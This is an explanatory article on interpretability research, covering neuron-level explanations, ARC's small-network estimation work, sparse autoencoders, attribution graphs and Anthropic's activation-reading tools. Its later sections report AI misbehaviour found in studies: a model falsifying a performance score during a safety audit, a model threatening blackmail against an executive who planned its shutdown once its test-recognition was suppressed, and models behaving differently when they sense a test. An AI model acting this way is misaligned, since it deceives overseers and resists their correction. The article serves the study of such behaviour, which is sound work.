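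Cammarata's preliminary estimate is higher still for Qwen3-32B, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or negative activations, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

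These figures measure different things, so they don't show progress from 1.7 to 90 per cent. In the 2023 project, an AI wrote an explanation of each neuron, and the researchers scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. The recent figures count neurons or poles that appear to have one main meaning. Someone can recognise that a neuron is about the *Titanic* without being able to predict how strongly it will fire on a given sentence.

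The models differ too, and a pole is only half a neuron. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in only 81 per cent of neurons. The comparison within GPT-2 XL is fairer, but the tests still differ, as does the quality of the explanation tools. Sampling error is a much smaller problem, since with 500 neurons it shifts the 70 per cent figure by only about four points either way.

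The result also depends on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, which an examiner could count as one meaning or several. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He thinks the exact score matters little and says he included one because early readers wanted it. thezvi also warns against treating the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like comparison. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) attributes researchers' earlier move away from neurons partly to the lack of a stated threshold and to readings that did not carry over from one study to the next.

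### What the critics dispute

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the essay may come to be seen as "a major moment in scientific history". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, so praise from OpenAI staff deserves a little less weight. Many specialists were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

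Nanda thinks Cammarata's standard for "one meaning" is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata replies in effect that polysemanticity often reflects the observer's ignorance, since meanings that look unrelated to us may be similar within the network. That may be true of the cat-and-car neuron, but this argument makes it hard to refute a claim that a neuron has one meaning, because a critic who finds two unrelated meanings may have missed the connection. Testing whether a description correctly predicts when a neuron will fire avoids much of this problem.

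Even a good description of a single neuron may be incomplete. In *Hindustan Times*, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Studying either neuron separately wouldn't reveal this. Cammarata accepts that researchers don't yet know how much combinations matter, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. A combination can affect the output only if something later in the network responds to it, so researchers can look for that response, as Cammarata did with the car and the dogs. This is much harder if the response is spread over thousands of neurons.

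Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds. As in a jigsaw, each neuron that people understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, so explaining a whole network might be easier than picking out one aspect of it, such as deception. He calls the strongest version of this hope highly speculative. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Understanding can be this limited even if most neurons have one main meaning, because a list of what neurons respond to doesn't explain how the model combines them to produce an answer.

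### The technical paper and outside tests

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the technical paper that the essay had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called "experts". When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the paper accepts that some are genuinely polysemantic.

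The researchers also had AI agents describe each neuron they tested, and gave the descriptions to another model. That model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison. One neuron in the paper responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, and a description that mentioned only Colorado might pass. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. These results answer part of Nanda's objection about loose standards, but a small average rise in loss could still hide a large effect on rare inputs, which matter most for safety.

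Research from outside Goodfire supports parts of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computations as the features from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in two contexts that have little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

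A model could have readable neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. She doesn't expect it in MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons even though the residual stream that connects them has overlapping features.

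*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the broadest outside test so far, but it covers only the claim that a model needs few of its neurons at a time. It measures how many neurons each of 23 models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's own test left out one expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model Goodfire tested needs 12 per cent of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8 per cent that Goodfire kept.

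Explaining one token from the largest Gemma 3 model would therefore mean accounting for hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a single clear meaning. Some may not, and inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90 per cent figure next by labelling neurons independently.

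## Fully explaining very small networks

Nobody can trace how a million neurons combine to produce an answer, so some researchers study networks small enough that they might explain everything. They need a way to tell when an explanation is complete, because it can sound convincing and agree with several experiments while leaving out part of the computation. Researchers have proposed measuring how short a proof of the network's accuracy the explanation allows, or checking whether it lets them estimate that accuracy without running the network on examples.

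### Addition on a circle

The best-known small network adds two whole numbers, starting again from zero when the total reaches 113, as a clock does at 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, but after much more training it began to get the unseen pairs right too.

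The researchers found that the network was doing trigonometry. It places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number, and it represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two angles using identities that people learn at school, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

A sum of 113 brings the angle back to where it started, so the network does not need a step to subtract 113. For each possible answer *c*, the network computes the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. With only one value of *k*, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network uses five values and adds up the scores. The wrong answers that score close to 1 are different for each *k*, so only the right answer scores close to 1 on all five.

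Nanda's group found these waves in both the parameters and the activations. When they removed all other frequencies from the output, the network's loss fell slightly, which suggests those frequencies were mostly noise.

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn a different algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies on the line at angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, so its direction still gives the sum, but its distance from the centre is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. That distance shrinks to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, and the network then has to rely on its other values of *k*. Small changes to the network's design or starting parameters could change which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran several at once. Both kinds of network can reach nearly perfect accuracy,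 so a researcher who assumed the first explanation also held for the next network could be wrong without noticing.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues suggested a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They asked how much computation it takes to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, even if nobody understands how it works. Understanding the network should make most of that computation unnecessary, so a better explanation should allow a shorter proof of a bound that is still close to the true accuracy.

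The networks find the largest of several numbers. In the main case, a network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. It has one attention layer and no MLP. Roughly, it gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most attention.

A proof can use this knowledge to group the inputs. For instance, the researchers showed that the network's worst-case inputs contain only the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number. The work of checking all such inputs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64 here, and 64³ is only 262,144. The resulting bound was looser than the one from running every input but still fairly close to the true accuracy.

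The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but at a given length, proofs based on a more faithful explanation gave tighter ones. Noise was a particular problem for the shortest proofs. Suppose the attention a number receives depends on its size plus a small random-looking error. The errors usually cancel, but a short proof can't check each one, so it has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer. These allowances add up through the network until the bound guarantees very little.

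Modular addition was hard to compress for another reason. The 2023 explanation described which products the network computes but not how its MLP produces them from ReLUs, so a proof still had to analyze the MLP in detail. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues found that in the averaging networks each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the sum of these areas approximates an integral.

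### Estimating accuracy without samples

A researcher who wants an estimate rather than a proof can assume that small errors mostly cancel unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Gabriel Wu (2024) tried this in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* on a network that finds the largest of several numbers. He wanted to estimate the average probability that the network gives to the right answer.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Jacob Hilton works, has turned this idea into a general test. Researchers estimate a network's average loss or accuracy by reasoning from its parameters, and they pass if their estimate is at least as accurate as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that researchers can always pass if they also have suitable advice about the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

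ARC calls such estimates "mechanistic", though it has no exact definition of the word. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives the usual rule of thumb, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, a researcher has to derive from the parameters whether they do so in general. The rule is meant for AI that behaves well in every test but badly in some rare situation, like the model with the planted 2024 trigger.

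Sampling is hard to beat as a way to measure how often a network is right. If a network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, testing it on 1,000 random inputs typically measures this to within 0.7 percentage points, whether or not anyone understands the network. But each further digit of precision in the estimate takes a hundred times as many inputs.

The most instructive examples come from *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026. One family is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence of *n* numbers. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and keep a memory of what came before, in this case in *h* neurons. At each step, every neuron multiplies the new number and the old value of each neuron by its own parameter, adds up the results,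 and applies ReLU. After the last number, the network scores each position and picks the one with the highest score.

This takes *h* parameters for the incoming number, *h*² for the connections between neurons and *hn* for the scores. ARC describes its work on three sizes:

| Neurons (*h*) | Numbers read (*n*) | Parameters (*h*² + *h* + *hn*) | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 | about 99.99% | Yes |
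| 4 | 3 | 16 + 4 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 256 + 16 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | Only partly |

### Ten parameters

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network led to a perfect handmade version in which every parameter is 1 or −1. This version is the easiest way to see how the network works.

Call the two neurons A and B, and suppose the numbers are 3 and then 5. At the first step, A receives 3 and B receives −3, which ReLU turns into 0. At the second step, A computes −A + B + 5, which is 2, and B computes A − B − 5, which is −2 and becomes 0. The score for the first position is A − B = 2, and for the second it is B − A = −2. The network picks the first position, which is correct because 3 is smaller. For any two numbers *x*₀ and *x*₁, the final value of A − B is *x*₁ − *x*₀, so the handmade network is always right.

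The trained network does nearly the same with less tidy parameters. Its ReLUs divide the plane of input pairs into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive. In four of the wedges, comparing *a*₀ with *a*₁ is enough to show that the network always answers correctly. In the other two, the network would be perfect only if *a*₀ and *a*₁ were equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048.

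The line at which the network changes its answer is therefore slightly tilted. The network is wrong in the two thin slivers between this line and the correct one, which together span about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, and ARC draws the inputs so that every direction from the origin is equally likely. The network should therefore be wrong about once in 2π × 2,048, or about 13,000, tries, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured. This calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to estimate the error rate as accurately.

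ARC also has a stricter standard for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. Each fact that has to be checked for an explanation, and that could equally well have been false, adds one bit of surprise. ARC checked the signs of all ten parameters and the sizes of four, which added 14 bits. The comparisons in four wedges added 4 more, and the two near-equalities added 11 each, since each had about a 1 in 2¹¹ chance of occurring by luck. ARC compares the total, 40 bits, with the number of bits of selection that training applied to the parameters. If an explanation needs many more coincidences than training could have produced, some of them probably have a common cause that the explanation leaves out.

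ARC considers 40 bits plausible for this network because training probably had to make those two pairs of numbers nearly equal, but ARC did not measure how much selection the training had applied.

### Why 432 parameters were too many

Going through the wedges one by one works only for the smallest network. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so both the computation and the surprise soon become too large. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to treat many regions together. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smallest one. ARC again built a better version by hand, with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

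The 432-parameter network has far too many regions even for that, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. Neurons 2 and 4 form a small circuit that tracks the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if all of those were negative), and neuron 4 holds how far the latest number exceeds it. Suppose the network reads 2, 7 and 5. After the 7, neuron 2 holds 2 and neuron 4 holds 5. At the next step, neuron 2 adds these to get 7. Neuron 4 subtracts the same total from the new number, 5, and ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

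Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this circuit. Each compares the latest number with a maximum, and for neurons 1 and 6 that maximum leaves out one particular earlier number. Leaving out a number is useful because, if it is the largest, the second-largest becomes the new maximum. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that reaches 99 per cent accuracy, but it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16.

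This accounts for five neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, so ARC could not separate them into small circuits. It also could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its handmade network. Even the descriptions of the five are approximate, and the errors grow as one neuron builds on another. ARC knew a good deal about the network but could not use this to make a competitive estimate of its accuracy. It says that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

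ARC invited others to try. So that nobody succeeds by luck, it suggests averaging the squared error over many copies of the network, each with noise added to its parameters.

Two readers described their progress in the comments on Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*. The first found a formula that gives the signals in four neurons from the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, though only about 95 per cent for some groups of inputs. The reader had not examined most of the other neurons and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

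The second reader found that removing almost any part of the network badly hurt its accuracy, so an explanation could ignore little of it. The network's memory follows a spiral as it reads, and the angle along the spiral indicates a position. The network uses a smaller shift in the memory to determine whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Someone then asked the reader to use this to estimate the network's accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the parameters instead of observing them. The reader began working out which neurons are active at each step, and reported getting close.

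The problem was still open on 31 August 2026. In a talk about these networks that day, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) described matching the accuracy of sampling as a practical intermediate target that can be surprisingly hard to reach.

### Networks with random parameters

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. Their parameters are random, so they contain no learned algorithm to discover, and researchers can focus on the mathematics of estimation.

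This mathematics is simple for a single neuron. If its input *x* follows the standard bell curve, the average of ReLU(*x*) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues extend this to whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They describe the activations in each layer by their averages, how they vary together, and further numbers that measure how far they depart from a bell curve. They then calculate how each layer changes these numbers, through to the output, dropping terms that are small in wide networks.

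They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough desired error, the best version of their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

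The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. The researchers gave it about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. Its typical error was less than 30 per cent for events with a probability 100 times lower than one in 5,695, while that many samples would usually include no such events. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random networks and the trained network becomes less random as it learns.

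Depth was also a problem in a public contest. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited people to improve on these methods. In the first phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One entrant, jamesrahenry, reports that another team replaced all the approximations in the standard formula method with the true values and found that it would still have come only about fifth. For the second phase, which closed to entries on 17 October 2026, the organisers chose networks four times as wide and half as deep to give formulas a better chance.

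According to jamesrahenry, entrants disclosed in nearly all the late write-ups from the contest's first phase that AI agents had largely run the experiments while a person directed and checked them. One entrant wrote an 82-page report without opening a code editor.

An AI also settled one of ARC's own questions. When someone estimates an average from *N* samples, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. Added up over every *N*, these errors grow without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic method could always do slightly better, so that its squared errors would add up to a finite total. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does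 not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires a method to do as well as sampling.

The stronger conjecture mattered because it might have given ARC an exact standard to replace the word "mechanistic". AI systems are good at searching for methods that meet an exact standard, but if the standard is only to beat sampling, they may find a cleverer way to sample. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, for example, often beat random sampling by spreading their samples more evenly, but they still rely on a network's behaviour on examples. ARC spent about a person-year on the conjecture, which Hilton and colleagues now call a strategic mistake because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a problem. ARC has since shifted effort to conceptual work, which AI is less able to do.

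### From 432 parameters to billions

A language model with 27 billion parameters is more than 60 million times as large as the network that ARC could not fully explain. ARC argues that researchers who hope to fully understand such models must first be able to easily explain networks with a few hundred parameters. Language models can also find the second-largest number in a list, so a complete explanation of one would have to cover how it does this, and nobody is close to explaining a frontier model that completely.

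However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle in the form of a network with about 2,500 linear layers, and a university student worked out what it did. People had designed this network by hand, using only whole numbers as parameters, and the student could see that its last two layers tested whether two 16-byte numbers were equal. The 432-parameter network is far smaller, but nobody designed it, and nothing in its training favored keeping its parts separate.

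Individual parts of larger trained networks may also be easier to explain. A network with only 16 neurons has to use almost all of them for everything, whereas a large one has room for separate parts, as in the image models that Cammarata retrained. But a large network would have vastly more parts to explain, and small errors in the explanations could still add up.

Much useful knowledge also falls short of ARC's standard. For example, researchers can find a faulty circuit without estimating a model's loss. ARC cares more about estimating the chance of rare disasters than about understanding for its own sake. Winer describes a plan in which researchers would look for structure as it forms during training, use it to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is low enough. An algorithm could do most of this without anyone following the details.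 If the plan worked, it could give people more control over AI without giving them much understanding of it.

The plan depends on a very bold conjecture. Wu and colleagues point out that if the conjecture is true, someone who knew enough about how two chess networks were trained could estimate how often one would beat the other without having them play a game. Among trained networks, ARC has come close to this kind of estimate only for those with a few dozen parameters.

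Language models raise two further difficulties. In ARC's small examples, the inputs follow a known mathematical distribution and the right answer has an exact definition. Nobody has a formula for what people will type into a chatbot, or an exact definition of which outputs would count as a catastrophe. Winer lists both among the things ARC still needs.

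## Partly explaining large language models

Nobody has fully explained even the 432-parameter network, so researchers who study large language models usually settle for explaining part of what a model does. They have four main tools. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into features, and attribution graphs trace how features lead to a particular answer. Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in sentences, and the Jacobian lens lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. Researchers have used each tool to find things that a model's output doesn't show. Each tool also misses a great deal, and researchers disagree about whether a complete explanation is still worth aiming for.

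### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Researchers adopted it to undo superposition. Suppose **x** is the list of numbers in a model's residual stream at one token. The autoencoder computes a strength *f*ᵢ for each feature by multiplying these numbers by learned weights, adding up the results and applying ReLU. It then rebuilds the list as

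**x̂** = *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ,

where each **d**ᵢ is an arrow of length 1 that the autoencoder has learned for that feature. (Real versions also add a constant.) Training minimises the average, over a great many activations, of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ).

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original list and the rebuilt one. The rest is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the active features' strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the list number by number, which would explain nothing. After training, researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic found its Golden Gate Bridge feature this way.

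The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of every feature. If a single feature is present with strength *a*, the squared error plus the penalty, (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, is lowest when *f* is *a* − λ/2, so the autoencoder misses features weaker than λ/2. Some later versions avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalizing them.

Absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to fix. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "the word *short*" by two arrows at right angles, and both have strength 1 whenever the word "short" appears. Using both adds a penalty of 2λ. A single arrow halfway between them, with strength √2, gives the same activation with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn a "short" feature that already includes the initial S, and its "begins with S" feature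 stays off for that word. Someone relying on a feature to detect deception could miss cases for the same reason. Keeping only the strongest features doesn't fix this, because using one feature instead of two still leaves a place for another.

The reconstruction error has stayed large too. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

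Astral Codex Ten adds that different teams have produced different feature lists for the same model, and that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might fire on any awe-inspiring text or on text unrelated to God. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random numbers at the start of training, and found that about 30 per cent of the features matched. A list that changes this much can't be the model's own list of concepts, though its features may still be useful.

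In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random parameters. These models had learned nothing, yet an automatic scoring method rated their features about as easy to interpret as those of trained models. Random layers still pass on information about which words are in the text, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word. A feature's clear label is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned to use that feature. The features found in trained models could still be real, and they tend to be more abstract than those found in random models.

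Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would at least make better detectors. The usual detector is a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, for example from harmful and harmless requests. A Google DeepMind team expected probes built from a few of the autoencoders' readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that they mostly didn't. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared autoencoder probes with ordinary methods on 113 datasets, including some with scarce or wrongly labelled examples. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

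However, a probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, and DeepMind still considers them powerful for finding features that nobody expected, such as those that represent whether a model has information about a person. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented another variant in June, so the method is still in use.

### Tracing a single answer

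A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Sparse autoencoders are awkward for tracing that path because each feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, so following one feature back through an MLP can involve all of them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, describes this problem and uses transcoders instead. A transcoder imitates the MLP. It takes the same input and predicts what the MLP will add to the residual stream, using only a few active features at a time.

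*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses a version of this. The researchers run the model on one prompt and replace its MLPs with transcoders. They add back whatever the transcoders got wrong and keep the attention patterns as they were on that prompt, so that the replacement model gives the same output as the original. With the attention patterns and corrections fixed, each active feature adds a definite amount to the input of each later one. The researchers calculate these amounts, remove the small ones and draw the rest as an attribution graph.

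For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A weaker route leads directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it identifies the state as a middle step.

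The graph doesn't explain why the attention heads moved the information about Texas to where the model used it, because the method takes the attention pattern as given. The corrections are another gap. When Anthropic's researchers tried the stand-in for a smaller, 18-layer model without the corrections, it chose the same next token as that model only about half the time. They also reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published cases are mostly successes. Each graph covers only one prompt, and reading a graph took a few hours even when the prompt was a few dozen words long. An AI agent working on a software task may read and write hundreds of thousands of words.

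### Describing activations in sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced a tool that describes a language model's activations in text anyone can read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two extra copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train the pair by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the score. The principle is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of features.

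This score does not directly reward text for being true or even readable. The pair would score just as well if the verbalizer wrote in a private code that the reconstructor could decode. In practice the descriptions are in plain language, probably because both copies start out as language models. The descriptions also became more informative as training went on, for example by revealing a user's occupation when the conversation had only hinted at it.

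Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had given a hidden motivation. The motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and auditors had to identify it. Without the autoencoders, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. With the autoencoders, they succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data that had caused the problem, but still failed in most cases.

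The tool has also helped with faults nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible.

Its most worrying results concern tests. In one test, Anthropic checks whether a model will do something destructive, such as deleting important files, while writing code. The descriptions mentioned being tested in 16 per cent of cases, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, the figure was 26 per cent. In real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, it was below 1 per cent.

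The low figure for real conversations makes it unlikely that the verbalizer mentions tests at random. But the verbalizer is itself a language model, and benchmark problems are recognizable. When an activation contains enough information about one, the verbalizer might conclude that it comes from a test even if the original model had not. The percentages are therefore best read as a warning that good test results may not carry over to real use.

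Descriptions can also be false. One listed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a text that did not contain it. Readers can catch such an error by checking the text, but they have nothing comparable to check when a description includes reasoning the model never did. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

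The verbalizer also requires a lot of computation because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 300 tokens per activation, describing one layer's activations for a 10,000-token conversation would take three million tokens, so Anthropic considers the tool impractical for reading every token of a long transcript.

### Words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens is much cheaper to run. Suppose a researcher slightly changes one number in the residual stream halfway through a model. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the numbers at the end, both for the current token and for later ones. A table of all such effects is called a Jacobian. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper that introduced the lens in July 2026, defines the table for layer ℓ as

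*J*_ℓ = average of ∂**h**(final, *t*′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, *t*),

where **h**(ℓ, *t*) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *t*′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts. On a single prompt, the table would mostly reflect what the model was doing with a concept there, whereas the average reflects a general readiness to mention it. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by *J*_ℓ and apply the model's own final step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

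Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in a reading taken partway through the model. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. They also replaced "France" with "China", and the same edit changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Several parts of the model therefore seem to use one shared representation.

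The researchers call these patterns the J-space and compare them to a "global workspace", a term from a neuroscience theory. In the theory, the brain's specialised systems work mostly in isolation, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a small shared channel that all the systems can use. The J-space contains only a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up under 10 per cent of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its contents, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The researchers take no position on whether the model has any experiences.

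The other nine tenths matter for safety. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model named the language as French but went on writing in Spanish. So some knowledge shapes what the model writes without passing through the part the lens can read. Harmful behaviour that the model had learned well enough might also bypass that part.

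Single words are also easy to misread. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score during a safety audit, the reading included "manipulation". Anthropic takes this as a sign of what the model intended, and it may well be, but programmers also use the term "data manipulation" for honest work.

Experiments that change the J-space give stronger evidence. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but it never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. However, Google DeepMind warns that side effects of the intervention itself are hard to rule out in such experiments.

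The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic form misses concepts that take more than one token to write. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* cautions that the J-space only approximates whatever working memory a model has. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some tokens add so much noise that they spoil the average. They grouped similar activations, calculated a separate table for each group and combined the tables with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. The improved lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

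### Whether to aim for a full explanation

DeepMind's interpretability team announced in a December 2025 essay that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, and in hindsight did not know how useful this was. It also saw no sign that the error would disappear, and regarded self-repair and the long, many-step tasks of modern AI agents as further obstacles.

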